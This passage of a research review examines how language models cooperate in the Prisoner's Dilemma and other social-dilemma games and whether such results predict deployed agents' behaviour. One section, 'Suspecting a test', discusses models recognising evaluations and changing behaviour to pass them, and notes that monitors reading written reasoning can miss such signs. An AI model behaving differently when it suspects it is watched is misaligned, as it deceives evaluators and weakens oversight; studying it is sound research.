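Pal and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 fifteen different roles, such as a ruthless equities trader or a community organiser. It cooperated most in altruistic roles and least in competitive ones. Han and colleagues found that some models cooperated more after being called selfish, so roles don't always work as intended. In the collective-risk game, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing when they were given a selfish goal and the risk was zero.

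A deployed agent's instructions usually concern someone else's interests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that assist users in fields such as medicine and finance. An agent asked to book freight as cheaply as possible could treat the user's savings as points to maximise, or it could also consider the haulier's interests. In Pal and colleagues' game, two sentences that differed in roughly this way produced opposite opening moves in three of the five models. This doesn't show which reading a model would adopt when working for a user, because all nine sentences concerned points that the prompt assigned to the model itself.

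### The same goal in different formats

Cooperation can change with the layout of the prompt, even when the payoffs and the goal stay fixed. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) extended their earlier audit of this problem. They ran each condition thirty times, using ten-round games with the standard payoffs. In single-agent games, a model played against four simple programs (tit-for-tat, always cooperate, always defect and a random player). In two-agent games, it played a copy of itself.

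They varied three parts of the prompt. The persona was a strategic player who wants a high long-run payoff and looks for patterns to exploit, described in prose, a bulleted list or a table. The description of the game used standard, moral or risk-related language. The history of play appeared as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. For each part, the table below gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. The single-agent figures average the size of the difference over the four opponents.

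| Model | Persona: single-agent | Persona: two-agent | Description: single-agent | Description: two-agent | History: single-agent | History: two-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58.9 | 75.2 | 24.3 | 19.3 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.9 | 77.7 | 11.2 | 3.3 | 11.4 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.4 | 36.0 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 8.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

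In two-agent games, the layout of the persona had the largest effect on cooperation for every model except DeepSeek, whose cooperation changed little under any variation. The history variation made a statistically significant difference only for GPT-5.2. Gemini's 9-point difference under the description variation was not statistically significant.

Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time when their persona was written as prose and 23% when it was written as a list. Such large gaps could come from the feedback loop that Liu and colleagues suggested, in which copies of a model lead each other to keep defecting. But interaction doesn't always enlarge a difference. When GPT-5.2's persona changed from prose to a table, cooperation differed by an average of 59 percentage points against the simple programs but fell by only about 1 point in two-agent games.

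The scores in Ye and colleagues' earlier paper help to explain this. Against a program that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round when given the table than when given the prose. Cooperating with that program earns 3 points a round and defecting earns 5, so the model must have almost always cooperated when given the prose and almost always defected when given the table. This difference did not show in self-play, where two copies given the table cooperated about 97% of the time.

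Before the first move, however, a model can't tell from the history whether it faces a program or a copy of itself. If it always opened by defecting against the program, it should have done the same against its copy, but then the copies could not have cooperated 97% of the time over ten rounds. The prompts for the two kinds of game probably differed in some other detail, and if so, interaction alone may not explain the differences between the games.

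The personas were also not perfectly equivalent. In the prose version, staying competitive is a clause at the end of a sentence about adjusting one's strategy, while in the list it is a separate line worded as a command. Every version combines a high long-run payoff with gaining an advantage, two goals that GPT-5 treated very differently in Pal and colleagues' experiment. A change of layout might alter which of these goals a model emphasises. Whatever the reason, researchers who tried only one layout would have called GPT-5.2 either very cooperative or rather uncooperative, depending on which layout they chose.

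In a 2024 study, Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari tested whether models respond to a game's structure or to the story around it by placing several two-player games in different social contexts. GPT-3.5 responded strongly to the context and reasoned poorly about the games. GPT-4 gave more weight to the structure but distinguished only roughly between types of game. Llama 2 responded to both structure and context. These models are now old, but the newer audit shows how much models still differ in this respect.

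In Ye and colleagues' audit, the moral description presented one choice as cooperating fairly and the other as exploiting the other person for personal gain. It raised cooperation between copies of GPT-5.2 by 19 percentage points over the standard description but had no significant effect on Claude or Gemini. The risk description presented cooperation as the safer choice, which is misleading because under the standard payoffs a defector gets at least 1 point and a cooperator may get 0. A difference in cooperation between these versions could therefore reflect what the model believed about the payoffs as well as its attitude to fairness.

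### Reasoning and free-riding

Several experiments suggest that reasoning makes models less cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o decided whether to contribute in a single-round public goods game for four players, with 100 trials per condition. It cooperated much less when the researchers had it reason step by step, and also less when it reconsidered its first decision. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason free-ride in public goods games.

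Free-riding earns a player the most in a single-round public goods game, so reasoning may simply help a model find the choice with the highest stated payoff, without giving less weight to other players' payoffs. A repeated game is a better test, because cooperating may then earn a player more points.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran such a test on one 14-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In 250 games against simple programs, they measured the model's probability of defecting before it had written any reasoning and again after its full reasoning.

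| Opponent | Chance of defecting before reasoning | Chance of defecting after reasoning | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 27% | 83% | Defect |
| Always defect | 34% | 94% | Defect |
| Random | 32% | 87% | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | 29% | 65% | Cooperate |

Reasoning made the model more likely to defect against every opponent. Against the unconditional cooperator, the chance of defection rose from 27% to 83%. As a result, the model scored more points against three of the four programs. It scored fewer against tit-for-tat, often because it abandoned a correct guess about its opponent while reasoning. The figures for play without reasoning come from forcing the model to answer immediately, which is unnatural for a model trained to reason, so they may not show how a model without that training would play.

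Other results don't fit a simple link between reasoning and selfishness. The models Tewolde and colleagues tested always defected in single rounds, with or without extended reasoning. GPT-5, which Pal and colleagues ran at high reasoning effort, kept opening with cooperation when told to maximise its points. Cooperation can also collapse when a model answers without explicit reasoning. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate under this condition fell from 99% with one round of history to 25% with eighty, while Gemma-3-12B's stayed at about 100% throughout.

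In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), Zheng, Zhou and Wang compared six models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and rock-paper-scissors. Reasoning models did better when the best move was obvious from the rules but had trouble adapting to their opponents. The researchers also found that each family of models had a stable style of play, which they attribute to training.

Reasoning models can differ greatly even under the same instructions. In Yadav and colleagues' free-sharing experiment, OpenAI's o3 explicitly reasoned about withholding information or bargaining with it in 39% of its private notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did so in theirs. Since the goal and payoffs were the same, a disposition left by training is a likely explanation. However, the notes may not show what caused the models' decisions, and the experiment did not identify which part of training was responsible.

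### Recognising the Prisoner's Dilemma

A model may also choose its moves by recalling what it learned about the game in training. Many textbooks describe the Prisoner's Dilemma and advise players to defect in a single round and to try tit-for-tat when the game is repeated.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues' prompt called the actions Cooperate and Defect but did not name the game or any strategy. In its written reasoning, the model still raised the possibility that its opponent was using "a Tit-for-Tat strategy", so it had connected the game with something it had learned in training. It defected anyway. The researchers also translated the model's internal activity into the words it was closest to producing, which often included "strategy" and "some players". They take this as a sign that the model recognised an economic game, but a prompt about opponents and payoffs could bring up such words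 even if the model had not identified this particular game.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) offers indirect evidence of recall. Giving a model solved examples reduced its success rate on two-player, two-action games from 34% to 10%. The paper suggests that the examples led the model to match patterns instead of calculating.

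In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that models do reason about the game. Their models faced situations that could not have appeared in earlier tournaments, played in distinct styles despite presumably being trained on the same literature, and explained how they were adapting to opponents. The distinct styles are the weakest evidence, since models could remember or apply the same literature differently. Adapting to an unfamiliar opponent is better evidence, but a model can adapt and still copy its opening move from that literature.

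Researchers can disguise the game to make recall less likely. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) presents it as an investment in a green or a blue project and quizzes the models on the rules before they play. According to Pal and colleagues, Akata and colleagues renamed the actions and replaced points with dollars or coins, and GPT-4 played consistently across these versions. GPT-4 may have understood the payoffs, or it may have recognised the game without the usual labels.

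A realistic story disguises the game more thoroughly. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns entries from a database of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, including 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas. In one, a defence minister asks whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. GPT-4o cooperated in 79%, though it never cooperated in Pal and colleagues' single round.

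This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recognition, because the stories also add possible harm to other people and have the model advise someone instead of collecting points itself. A model that gives weight to the dangers of an arms race may not rank the minister's "best outcome" first, in which case its payoffs aren't those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Suspecting a test

Cobben and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 5 to check the reasoning of ten models for signs that they recognised a test and changed their behaviour to pass it. Such signs appeared in 0.34% of samples on average, and in no more than 2% for any model.

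This method detects only what a model writes down. In more than 70% of the rounds that Tirapongprasert and colleagues examined, words about exploitation or punishment appeared in the model's internal activity but never in its written reasoning. Signs that a model is treating the game as a test could also appear only in its internal activity, but neither study looked for them there.

A model that suspects it is being tested may cooperate more if it thinks researchers are checking whether it is nice, or defect more if it thinks they are checking its game theory. This suspicion could also partly explain why stated payoffs affect models' choices. Perrault and Wilder suggest that models may pursue points in a role-play because training has taught them to score well on anything that looks like an evaluation. If so, removing every sign of a test could also remove the model's reason to pursue the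 points. Researchers could check this by adding and removing such signs while keeping the payoffs and the assigned goal the same.

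## The argument from game results to deployed behaviour

Researchers who have language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma usually care less about the game than about how AI agents will behave when they negotiate, buy things or share resources on someone's behalf. A game result has external validity to the extent that it holds in such situations outside the experiment.

A game result might support a claim about how often a model will cooperate when deployed, for instance that a model which cooperates in 70% of rounds will cooperate about 70% of the time in deployment. It might support a ranking, such as that model A will cooperate more than model B. Or it might support a claim about the direction in which a change in payoffs shifts behaviour, such as that a model will cooperate more when defection becomes less profitable.

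One of these claims can be true when another is false. Suppose model A cooperates 80% of the time in the game and 40% in deployment, while model B cooperates 60% and 20% of the time. The game results give the wrong level for both models but the right ranking. A prediction about direction can be right even when the level and the ranking are wrong, because it depends only on how each model's own behaviour changes.

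### How recent studies make the inference

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for the repeated game instead of choosing one move at a time. Each model wrote 25 strategies in ordinary language for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral). It did this under three prompt styles: a plain one, one that also asked the model to criticise and revise its strategy, and one that disguised the game as a story, such as a trade negotiation. GPT-4o translated all the strategies into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds under the standard payoffs.

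The researchers then simulated competition among twelve players, each with one attitude. In every step, all the players met, and the simulation copied one of them with a probability proportional to its points. The copy replaced a player chosen at random. This continued until only one attitude was left. If points made no difference, each attitude's chance of winning would equal its share of the starting population.

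With four players of each attitude and the plain prompt, the aggressive attitude won 14% of the simulations for GPT-4o and 4% for Claude, well below the 33% expected by chance. When eight of the twelve players started aggressive, that attitude won 66% for GPT-4o and 36% for Claude, compared with the 67% expected by chance. Willis and colleagues present these results as insights into how systems of deployed agents might behave in the long run.

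Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. In balanced populations that made no mistakes, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt style. He advises designers that the choice of provider strongly predicts how a deployed system will behave. But with the plain prompt, the aggressive attitude won only about 2% of simulations for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly differs from the other models in this comparison, and one of those is also a Google model.

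*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition. In ten games about cooperation, average cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's four larger models all averaged between 69% and 72%, but OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 54% and Google's from 8% to 57%, so knowing that a model comes from OpenAI or Google does little to predict how often it cooperates.

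Affonso argues that these differences determine outcomes when agents act for people. For example, he says a company replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get an agent that defects 33 times as often. But in his data, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, so defection less than doubles, from about 50% to 94%. The factor of 33 is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

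To get from any of these results to a claim about deployment, one has to assume four things:

1. The measured cooperation doesn't depend on incidental features of the test, such as its wording.
2. The payoffs in deployment resemble those in the test.
3. The agent pursues the same goal in both.
4. The agent meets similar partners, for a similar length of time, and can observe similar things about them.

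Predicting the level of cooperation requires all four. A ranking of models by how much they cooperate can still hold if a difference between test and deployment affects every model equally. A prediction of whether cooperation will rise or fall when incentives change can still hold if the difference doesn't reverse the model's response to them.

### Incidental features of the test

Ye and colleagues found that changing the layout of a persona could shift cooperation between copies of GPT-5.2 by 75 percentage points. If all models shifted by the same amount, we could still predict how they rank, though not how much each one cooperates. But Zúñiga Bolívar's results suggest that prompt style affects rankings too. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude won when eight of the twelve players started with it and no player made mistakes.

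| Model | Plain prompt | Story | Criticise and revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% |

Claude looks the most resistant to aggression under two of the prompt styles and close to the least resistant under the third. Zúñiga Bolívar ran 500 simulations per condition, so chance in the simulations explains little of this difference. However, every simulation drew on the same 25 strategies per attitude, and a new set might give different results.

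The translation into code is another incidental feature. In the four-model study, each model translated its own strategies, so a model's programming skill could affect its apparent cooperativeness. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) therefore used a single translator, GPT-5.4 Mini, for strategies by four Chinese models. The cooperative attitude won most often in six of twelve combinations with this translator and in nine with a different one. Small differences could change which attitude won most often, because the cooperative and neutral strategies behaved almost identically and often nearly tied. The aggressive attitude won at most 23% of the simulations in these balanced populations, and its pattern across the four models persisted with the second translator.

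Researchers can measure how sensitive models are to wording, and some models are less sensitive than others. Huynh and colleagues tested two paraphrases of the prompt for their collective-risk game. Four of the five models changed their average contribution by no more than one unit out of 40, but Grok 4.20's fell from 35 units to 21 under one paraphrase. An evaluator who tries several wordings can at least learn which models need more caution.

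Averaging over many wordings only partly solves the problem, though. A company normally deploys an agent with one set of instructions, and the average over a researcher's prompts may be far from the behaviour those instructions produce. Including the company's own instructions among the versions tested would be more informative.

### The payoffs in deployment

Deployed agents rarely receive a payoff table, and the evolutionary studies of attitudes in the Prisoner's Dilemma all use the standard one. Their simulations copy players in proportion to their average payoff, so a player who averages 3 points is three times as likely to be copied as one who averages 1. Adding 10 to every payoff leaves the game strategically unchanged, but the averages become 13 and 11, and the more successful player is only 1.2 times as likely to be copied. Competition then hardly favours any attitude, so each attitude's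 chance of winning is close to its starting share. The reported percentages therefore depend partly on setting the lowest payoff at zero.

Affonso varied the payoffs across four Prisoner's Dilemma tables, but the tables' names are misleading. The last column below shows how confident a player in a ten-round game must be that the partner will cooperate to justify cooperating.

| Affonso's name | T, R, P, S | g | l | K | Belief needed |
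|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Canonical | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 6% |
| Medium | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 6% |
| Harsh | 7, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 7% |

The "mild" table lowers the temptation payoff but also raises the payoff for mutual defection. As a result, cooperating under it requires the most trust of the four, and it has the lowest cooperation index. Under the "harsh" table, the temptation payoff is so high that taking turns defecting gives both players a higher average payoff than steady cooperation, so a cooperation rate of 50% could be the best outcome for the pair. Affonso's headline rates average over all these tables and six other games, so they don't correspond to any one incentive a deployed agent might face.

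A defender of game tests can reply that the payoffs don't have to match exactly. If an evaluator can roughly estimate a deployment's payoffs, it may be enough to test payoff tables on either side of the estimate. Whether a rough estimate is good enough depends on how close the deployment's payoffs are to a threshold.

### Two agents sharing a service

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) motivate *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* with the example of AI assistants that share a service with a limit on requests. If too many assistants send requests aggressively, the service slows down for everyone. They point out that programs collecting training data for language models have already caused a similar problem, competing so aggressively to download from small code-hosting websites that some of the sites went down.

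Suppose two delivery companies, Alder and Birch, each run an agent that gets traffic information from the same online service. Each agent can pace its requests or flood the service with them. Pacing counts as cooperation. An engineer at Alder estimates the number of requests per minute that the service would answer for each company:

| | Birch paces | Birch floods |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder paces** | 30, 30 | 16, 36 |
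| **Alder floods** | 36, 16 | 20, 20 |

If each answered request is worth one point, T = 36, R = 30, P = 20 and S = 16, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma with g = 0.6 and l = 0.4. Cooperation can be an equilibrium if the agents expect to meet for at least 1 + g = 1.6 rounds on average, and it is risk dominant if they expect at least 1 + g + l = 2 rounds. If the agents can change their behaviour every minute, each minute is a round. If they also use the service at the same time for 2.5 minutes on average, pacing looks like a good choice for Alder, provided the company thinks Birch's agent is at least 31% likely to reciprocate.

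The engineer is probably least sure of P, because the two agents may rarely have flooded the service at the same time. Only the estimate of P changes in the next table.

| True value of P | g | l | Average rounds for equilibrium | Average rounds for risk dominance | Situation at 2.5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.40 | −0.07 | – | – | The game is Chicken |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 2.0 | Cooperation is risk dominant |
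| 23 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.9 | 2.9 | Cooperation is only an equilibrium |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.67 | 3.0 | 6.7 | Cooperation is not an equilibrium |

Cooperation stops being risk dominant once P exceeds 22, which takes an error of just over 10%. At P = 23, Alder needs to be 61% confident in Birch's agent, about twice as confident as before. If the service penalises simultaneous flooding more severely than the engineer thinks, P could fall below 16. The game is then Chicken, and pacing is the best reply to an agent that floods.

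The value of a request is uncertain too. If Alder's drivers need only 30 answers a minute, the extra six are worthless, and the company has no reason to flood the service.

Many models change their behaviour only slightly when payoffs change, so Alder's agent might behave the same way in all four rows. The error would still matter, because the same behaviour could serve the company well in one row and badly in another. Alder cannot tell from a cooperation rate measured under the standard payoffs which row it is in, or whether its agent would behave differently in another row.

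### The agent's goal

Agents in these games play for points that a prompt assigns to them, whereas Alder's agent works for Alder. Pal and colleagues found that a single sentence about the goal can reverse a model's opening move, so an agent's goal could matter more than which model it uses.

In a 2026 experiment, Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three group games, with instructions to be either selfish or concerned for the group. They recorded how often each strategy cooperated across all possible histories of the other players' moves. In the public goods game, Claude's strategies cooperated 68% of the time with the group-minded instructions and 8% with the selfish ones. GPT's rates were 67% and 9%, and Gemini's were 39% and 14%. With selfish instructions, the three models differed by only 6 points. Knowing a company's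 instructions would therefore be more useful than knowing whether it uses Claude or GPT.

This also suggests an answer to the objection. Deployed agents get their goals from instructions too, so an evaluator can put those instructions into the game. Willis and colleagues regard their two attitudes as the kind of high-level direction users might give an assistant.

But a model may respond differently to the same goal when the consequences seem real. In the 2025 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story in which scientists could share or hide their findings. The refusals stopped after the researchers moved the story from academic science to commercial engineering. A model might therefore exploit its partner for abstract points but refuse to do so at work, or do the opposite, depending on whom the exploitation appears to harm.

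### Partners, length and observability

If a model responds to cooperation with cooperation and to defection with defection, its cooperation rate depends on its partners. This complicates Affonso's comparison, because his models did not all face the same partners. Sixteen played each other, copies of themselves and simple programs, while the other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only simple programs.

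His data on how models respond to their partners show how much this could matter. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had defected. Claude Haiku 4.5, which belonged to the group of sixteen, cooperated 69% of the time after cooperation and 5% after defection. Opus's partners cooperated in 72% of the relevant rounds, and Haiku's in 50%.

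These figures imply that after the first round, Opus cooperated about 68% of the time and Haiku about 37%. If Opus had responded the same way to partners who cooperated only half the time, its rate would have been about 49%, and the gap between the models would have shrunk from 32 points to 12. This calculation probably overcorrects, since a more cooperative model also gets more cooperation from partners that reciprocate. Still, much of the gap may come from differences in the partners the models played.

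The end of a game can also change how models rank. In the announced last round, Opus cooperated 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell from 54% in round nine to zero in round ten. This difference would matter a lot in the final transaction of a contract but very little in a relationship with no fixed end.

Larger groups also did worse in a 2026 study by Willis and colleagues, which simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. When agents played the public goods game in groups of four, the population achieved 65% of the possible gain in welfare. In groups of 64, it achieved 4%, and selfish attitudes took over. Payoffs explain part of this difference. The experimenters doubled the common pot whatever the group size, so a player who contributed one unit got back 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. The researchers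 say their results indicate risks and differences between models, and are not precise predictions of deployment.

Huynh and colleagues found that population size can determine which model competition favours. In simulations with six agents, the most successful model was Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least relative to its partners. Groups then reached their target less often than if the models had been chosen at random. With 30 agents, competition favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

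Deployed agents may also be unable to see what others did. If the service slows down, Alder's agent can't tell whether Birch's agent is flooding it or traffic is simply heavy. An agent using tit-for-tat might retaliate against a partner that did nothing wrong. In the evolutionary studies of the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs saw every move, though in the versions with random errors they couldn't tell whether a move was intended. In the group games of Willis and colleagues' 2026 study, the programs saw how many players had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones.

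The most promising reply is to measure how a model responds after cooperation, after defection and in a last round, rather than treating its overall cooperation rate as the result. An evaluator can then combine these measurements with the partners and interaction length expected in deployment, as in the calculation for Opus. This works only if the model responds the same way outside the game.

### The same dispute about people

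Economists have argued for years about whether games with human players predict behaviour elsewhere. Steven Levitt and John List warned in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007) that such games may exaggerate how generous people are. In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide some money with a stranger who has no say. Typically, more than 60% of people give something, and the average gift is about 20% of the money, but people seldom give cash to anonymous strangers outside the laboratory.

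Levitt and List pointed out that participants know a researcher is watching, play for small sums, face an artificial situation and have chosen to take part. They cited List's work with sports-card dealers, among other examples. In an experiment, dealers who received a generous offer returned the favour with better cards. In the actual market, where they did not know anyone was studying them, dealers with little prospect of repeat business returned the favour much less.

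Colin Camerer disagreed in *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics*. He argued that results usually agree when researchers deliberately match an experiment to the field situation, and that nobody had produced replicated evidence to the contrary. He also questioned whether experiments need to resemble a particular setting, because many test general principles.

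For *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez (2019) had the same people play several standard games and respond to real requests for help or donations. Choices in the games poorly explained how people responded to the requests or how they said they had behaved in the past. The researchers also reviewed earlier studies and found that only about 40% of the reported correlations between games and field behaviour were statistically significant.

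Camerer's position is compatible with these results. He was mainly discussing experiments designed to resemble a specific situation, while Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez asked whether abstract games identify people who are more helpful in general. Affonso's ranking of models is closer to this general use of games, though a game that reproduced Alder's instructions, payoffs and partners would be closer to the experiments Camerer discussed.

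A single decision to help someone is a noisy measure of a person's character, which weakens any correlation with that person's behaviour in a game. Researchers can put a language model in the same situation thousands of times, so its average behaviour is much easier to measure. Levitt and List's point about scrutiny still applies, because a model may behave differently when a situation looks like a test.

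### Similar totals from different behaviour

A game may predict the level of cooperation correctly, but for the wrong reasons. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people who had played a Prisoner's Dilemma on a network. Each player chose one move per round and played it against all their neighbours. Two cooperators got 7 points each, a player who defected against a cooperator got 10, and players got nothing in every other case.

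The researchers first tried nine open-weight models on a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each. They chose a version of Llama 4 for the main comparison because its total came closest to the human total. They also used an irregular network of 604 players, and repeated both experiments with neighbours that changed every round. The table shows the average cooperation rate and the standard deviation, which measures how much individual players differed.

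| Network | People: average | Llama 4: average | People: standard deviation | Llama 4: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Irregular | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 points | 14.8 points |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 points | 4.7 points |
| Irregular, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 points | 8.9 points |

The averages are within 10 points of each other, and in both populations cooperation fell early and then levelled off. This is a fairly loose match for the best of nine models. The populations differed much more at the level of individual players. People varied widely, while the copies of Llama 4 mostly behaved alike, except on the irregular network with fixed neighbours, where some players had many more neighbours than others.

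The model also followed a different rule from people. On the fixed grid, its probability of cooperating again after a cooperative move differed from the human figure by 39 percentage points on average. After a defection, its response to cooperative neighbours was the opposite of people's. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought some statistics closer to the human data but did not remove these differences.

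Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that a simulation that matches people's overall level of cooperation may be useful for forecasting that level under similar conditions, but not for predicting how individuals would respond to a new incentive or intervention. Suppose a city wanted to know whether paying a few residents to cooperate would encourage their neighbours to do the same. A simulation with Llama 4 could start from roughly the right level of cooperation and still predict a change in the wrong direction.

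## Tests of whether games predict behaviour in tasks and markets

To test whether games predict behaviour elsewhere, researchers have to observe the same models in games and in tasks closer to their deployed work. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) does this with 41 open-weight models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Copies of each model played six games, and teams of copies then analysed data and wrote scientific reports.

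### Forty-one models in games and research teams

Each game had two groups of five players by default.

| Game | What each player does | Best choice for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Chooses an effort from 0 to 10, and earns twice the lowest effort of all ten players minus their own effort | 10 |
| Common pool | Takes 0 to 10 units from a pool of 100, after which the remainder triples and all players share it | 0 |
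| Common pool with sanctions | Does the same, then may pay to punish members of their own group | 0 |
| Collective risk | Contributes in each of ten rounds towards a target of 100, with a 50% chance that everyone loses their savings if the total falls short | An equal share of the target |
| O-ring | Withdraws 0 to 10 units from a shared pool to improve the quality of their work, which multiplies with that of their group | 6 |
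| Public goods | Divides 10 units between keeping them, a group pool and a pool for all ten players | All to the group pool |

None of these is an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, although the common-pool and public goods games contain the same conflict. A player who takes one more unit from the common pool gains that unit and loses only 0.3 units of the shared remainder. The weakest-link game is closer to a Stag Hunt, because a player does best by making a high effort if everyone else does.

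For the research task, four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence, from preparing the data to writing the report. All the teams shared one budget of between $0.50 and $10, which they spent by using the model. GPT-5.4 mini scored the reports from 0 to 1 on accuracy, completeness and quality. Accuracy was whether a report contained the correct findings, and completeness was the share of required sections it included. Quality depended on features such as specific numbers, statistical tests and references to other teams' work.

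The next table shows how much each score changes when a model's behaviour in a game is one standard deviation higher and the other variables in the regression stay the same. An asterisk marks the only value whose 95% credible interval includes zero.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, weakest link | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contribution, collective risk | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
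| Withdrawal, O-ring | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Amount taken, common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043* |
| Amount taken, common pool with sanctions | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Contribution to the group pool, public goods | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

The regression controls for model size, whether the model was a reasoning variant, and scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge and mathematics. It also controls for the task, the budget, how much of the budget the agents could see, team size and one variation in the prompt. The associations therefore do not arise only because larger or more capable models do better at everything, at least as far as these tests measure capability. Kumar and colleagues call them predictive associations and do not claim that a cooperative disposition causes better reports.

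Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game wrote more accurate reports, but the reports were less complete and of lower quality. Models that contributed more to the public goods pool wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Only O-ring withdrawals were associated with all three outcomes in the same direction, which Kumar and colleagues interpret as a benefit of conserving shared resources.

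But withdrawing less is not always cooperative in the O-ring game. If all ten players withdraw 6 units, both groups reach the required output and each player earns 20 − 6 = 14. If they all withdraw 5, both groups fail and each player loses 5. A low average withdrawal may therefore mean that a model is conserving resources sensibly or that it is making production impossible.

The common-pool results are also hard to interpret. Taking more is associated with much higher quality in one version and much lower quality in the other, although the choice is nearly the same in both. Models that take a lot in one version probably do so in the other too, and the regression can then produce large coefficients that mostly cancel out. A model that takes one standard deviation more in both versions is predicted to produce reports that are somewhat less accurate (−0.045) but higher in quality (+0.131), and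 to finish more of them (about +0.35 for completeness).

The credible intervals may also be too narrow. The regression has 3,473 observations, but each model's game behaviour is the same in all of its observations, so the evidence about the games comes from only 41 models. The regression has no separate term for each model, so it doesn't account for a model doing unusually well or badly in every condition for reasons the controls miss.

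The study tests whether a change that increases cooperation in games also helps elsewhere. In the games, prompting the models to think about what other agents believe and want moved their play closer to the best outcome for everyone. In the research task, the same kind of prompt raised completeness by 0.023 but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality.

The research task also lacked a conflict of interest, because all the teams were working toward the same report and no agent could gain by letting another team fail. Kumar and colleagues used synthetic data, which gave them known answers to check against but made the task less realistic. They varied some payoffs in the games but did not test whether a model's response to those changes predicted its response to incentives in research.

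They argue that games are practical because they are quick to run. One run of all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one research run. About twenty runs of the games give reliable averages and take roughly as long as three research runs. The games could help a developer choose which models to try first for a team with a shared goal, but they provide little evidence about agents that work for competing companies.

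### Helping less when it costs more

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studied whether models act as if other models' welfare matters, using five models in seven settings. It varied more directly how much a model gave up by helping. In one setting, Claude Opus 4.8 monitored conversations between AI agents and saw one agent insult another. The insulted agent did its work competently but said the insults upset it. Claude could intervene or let the conversation continue.

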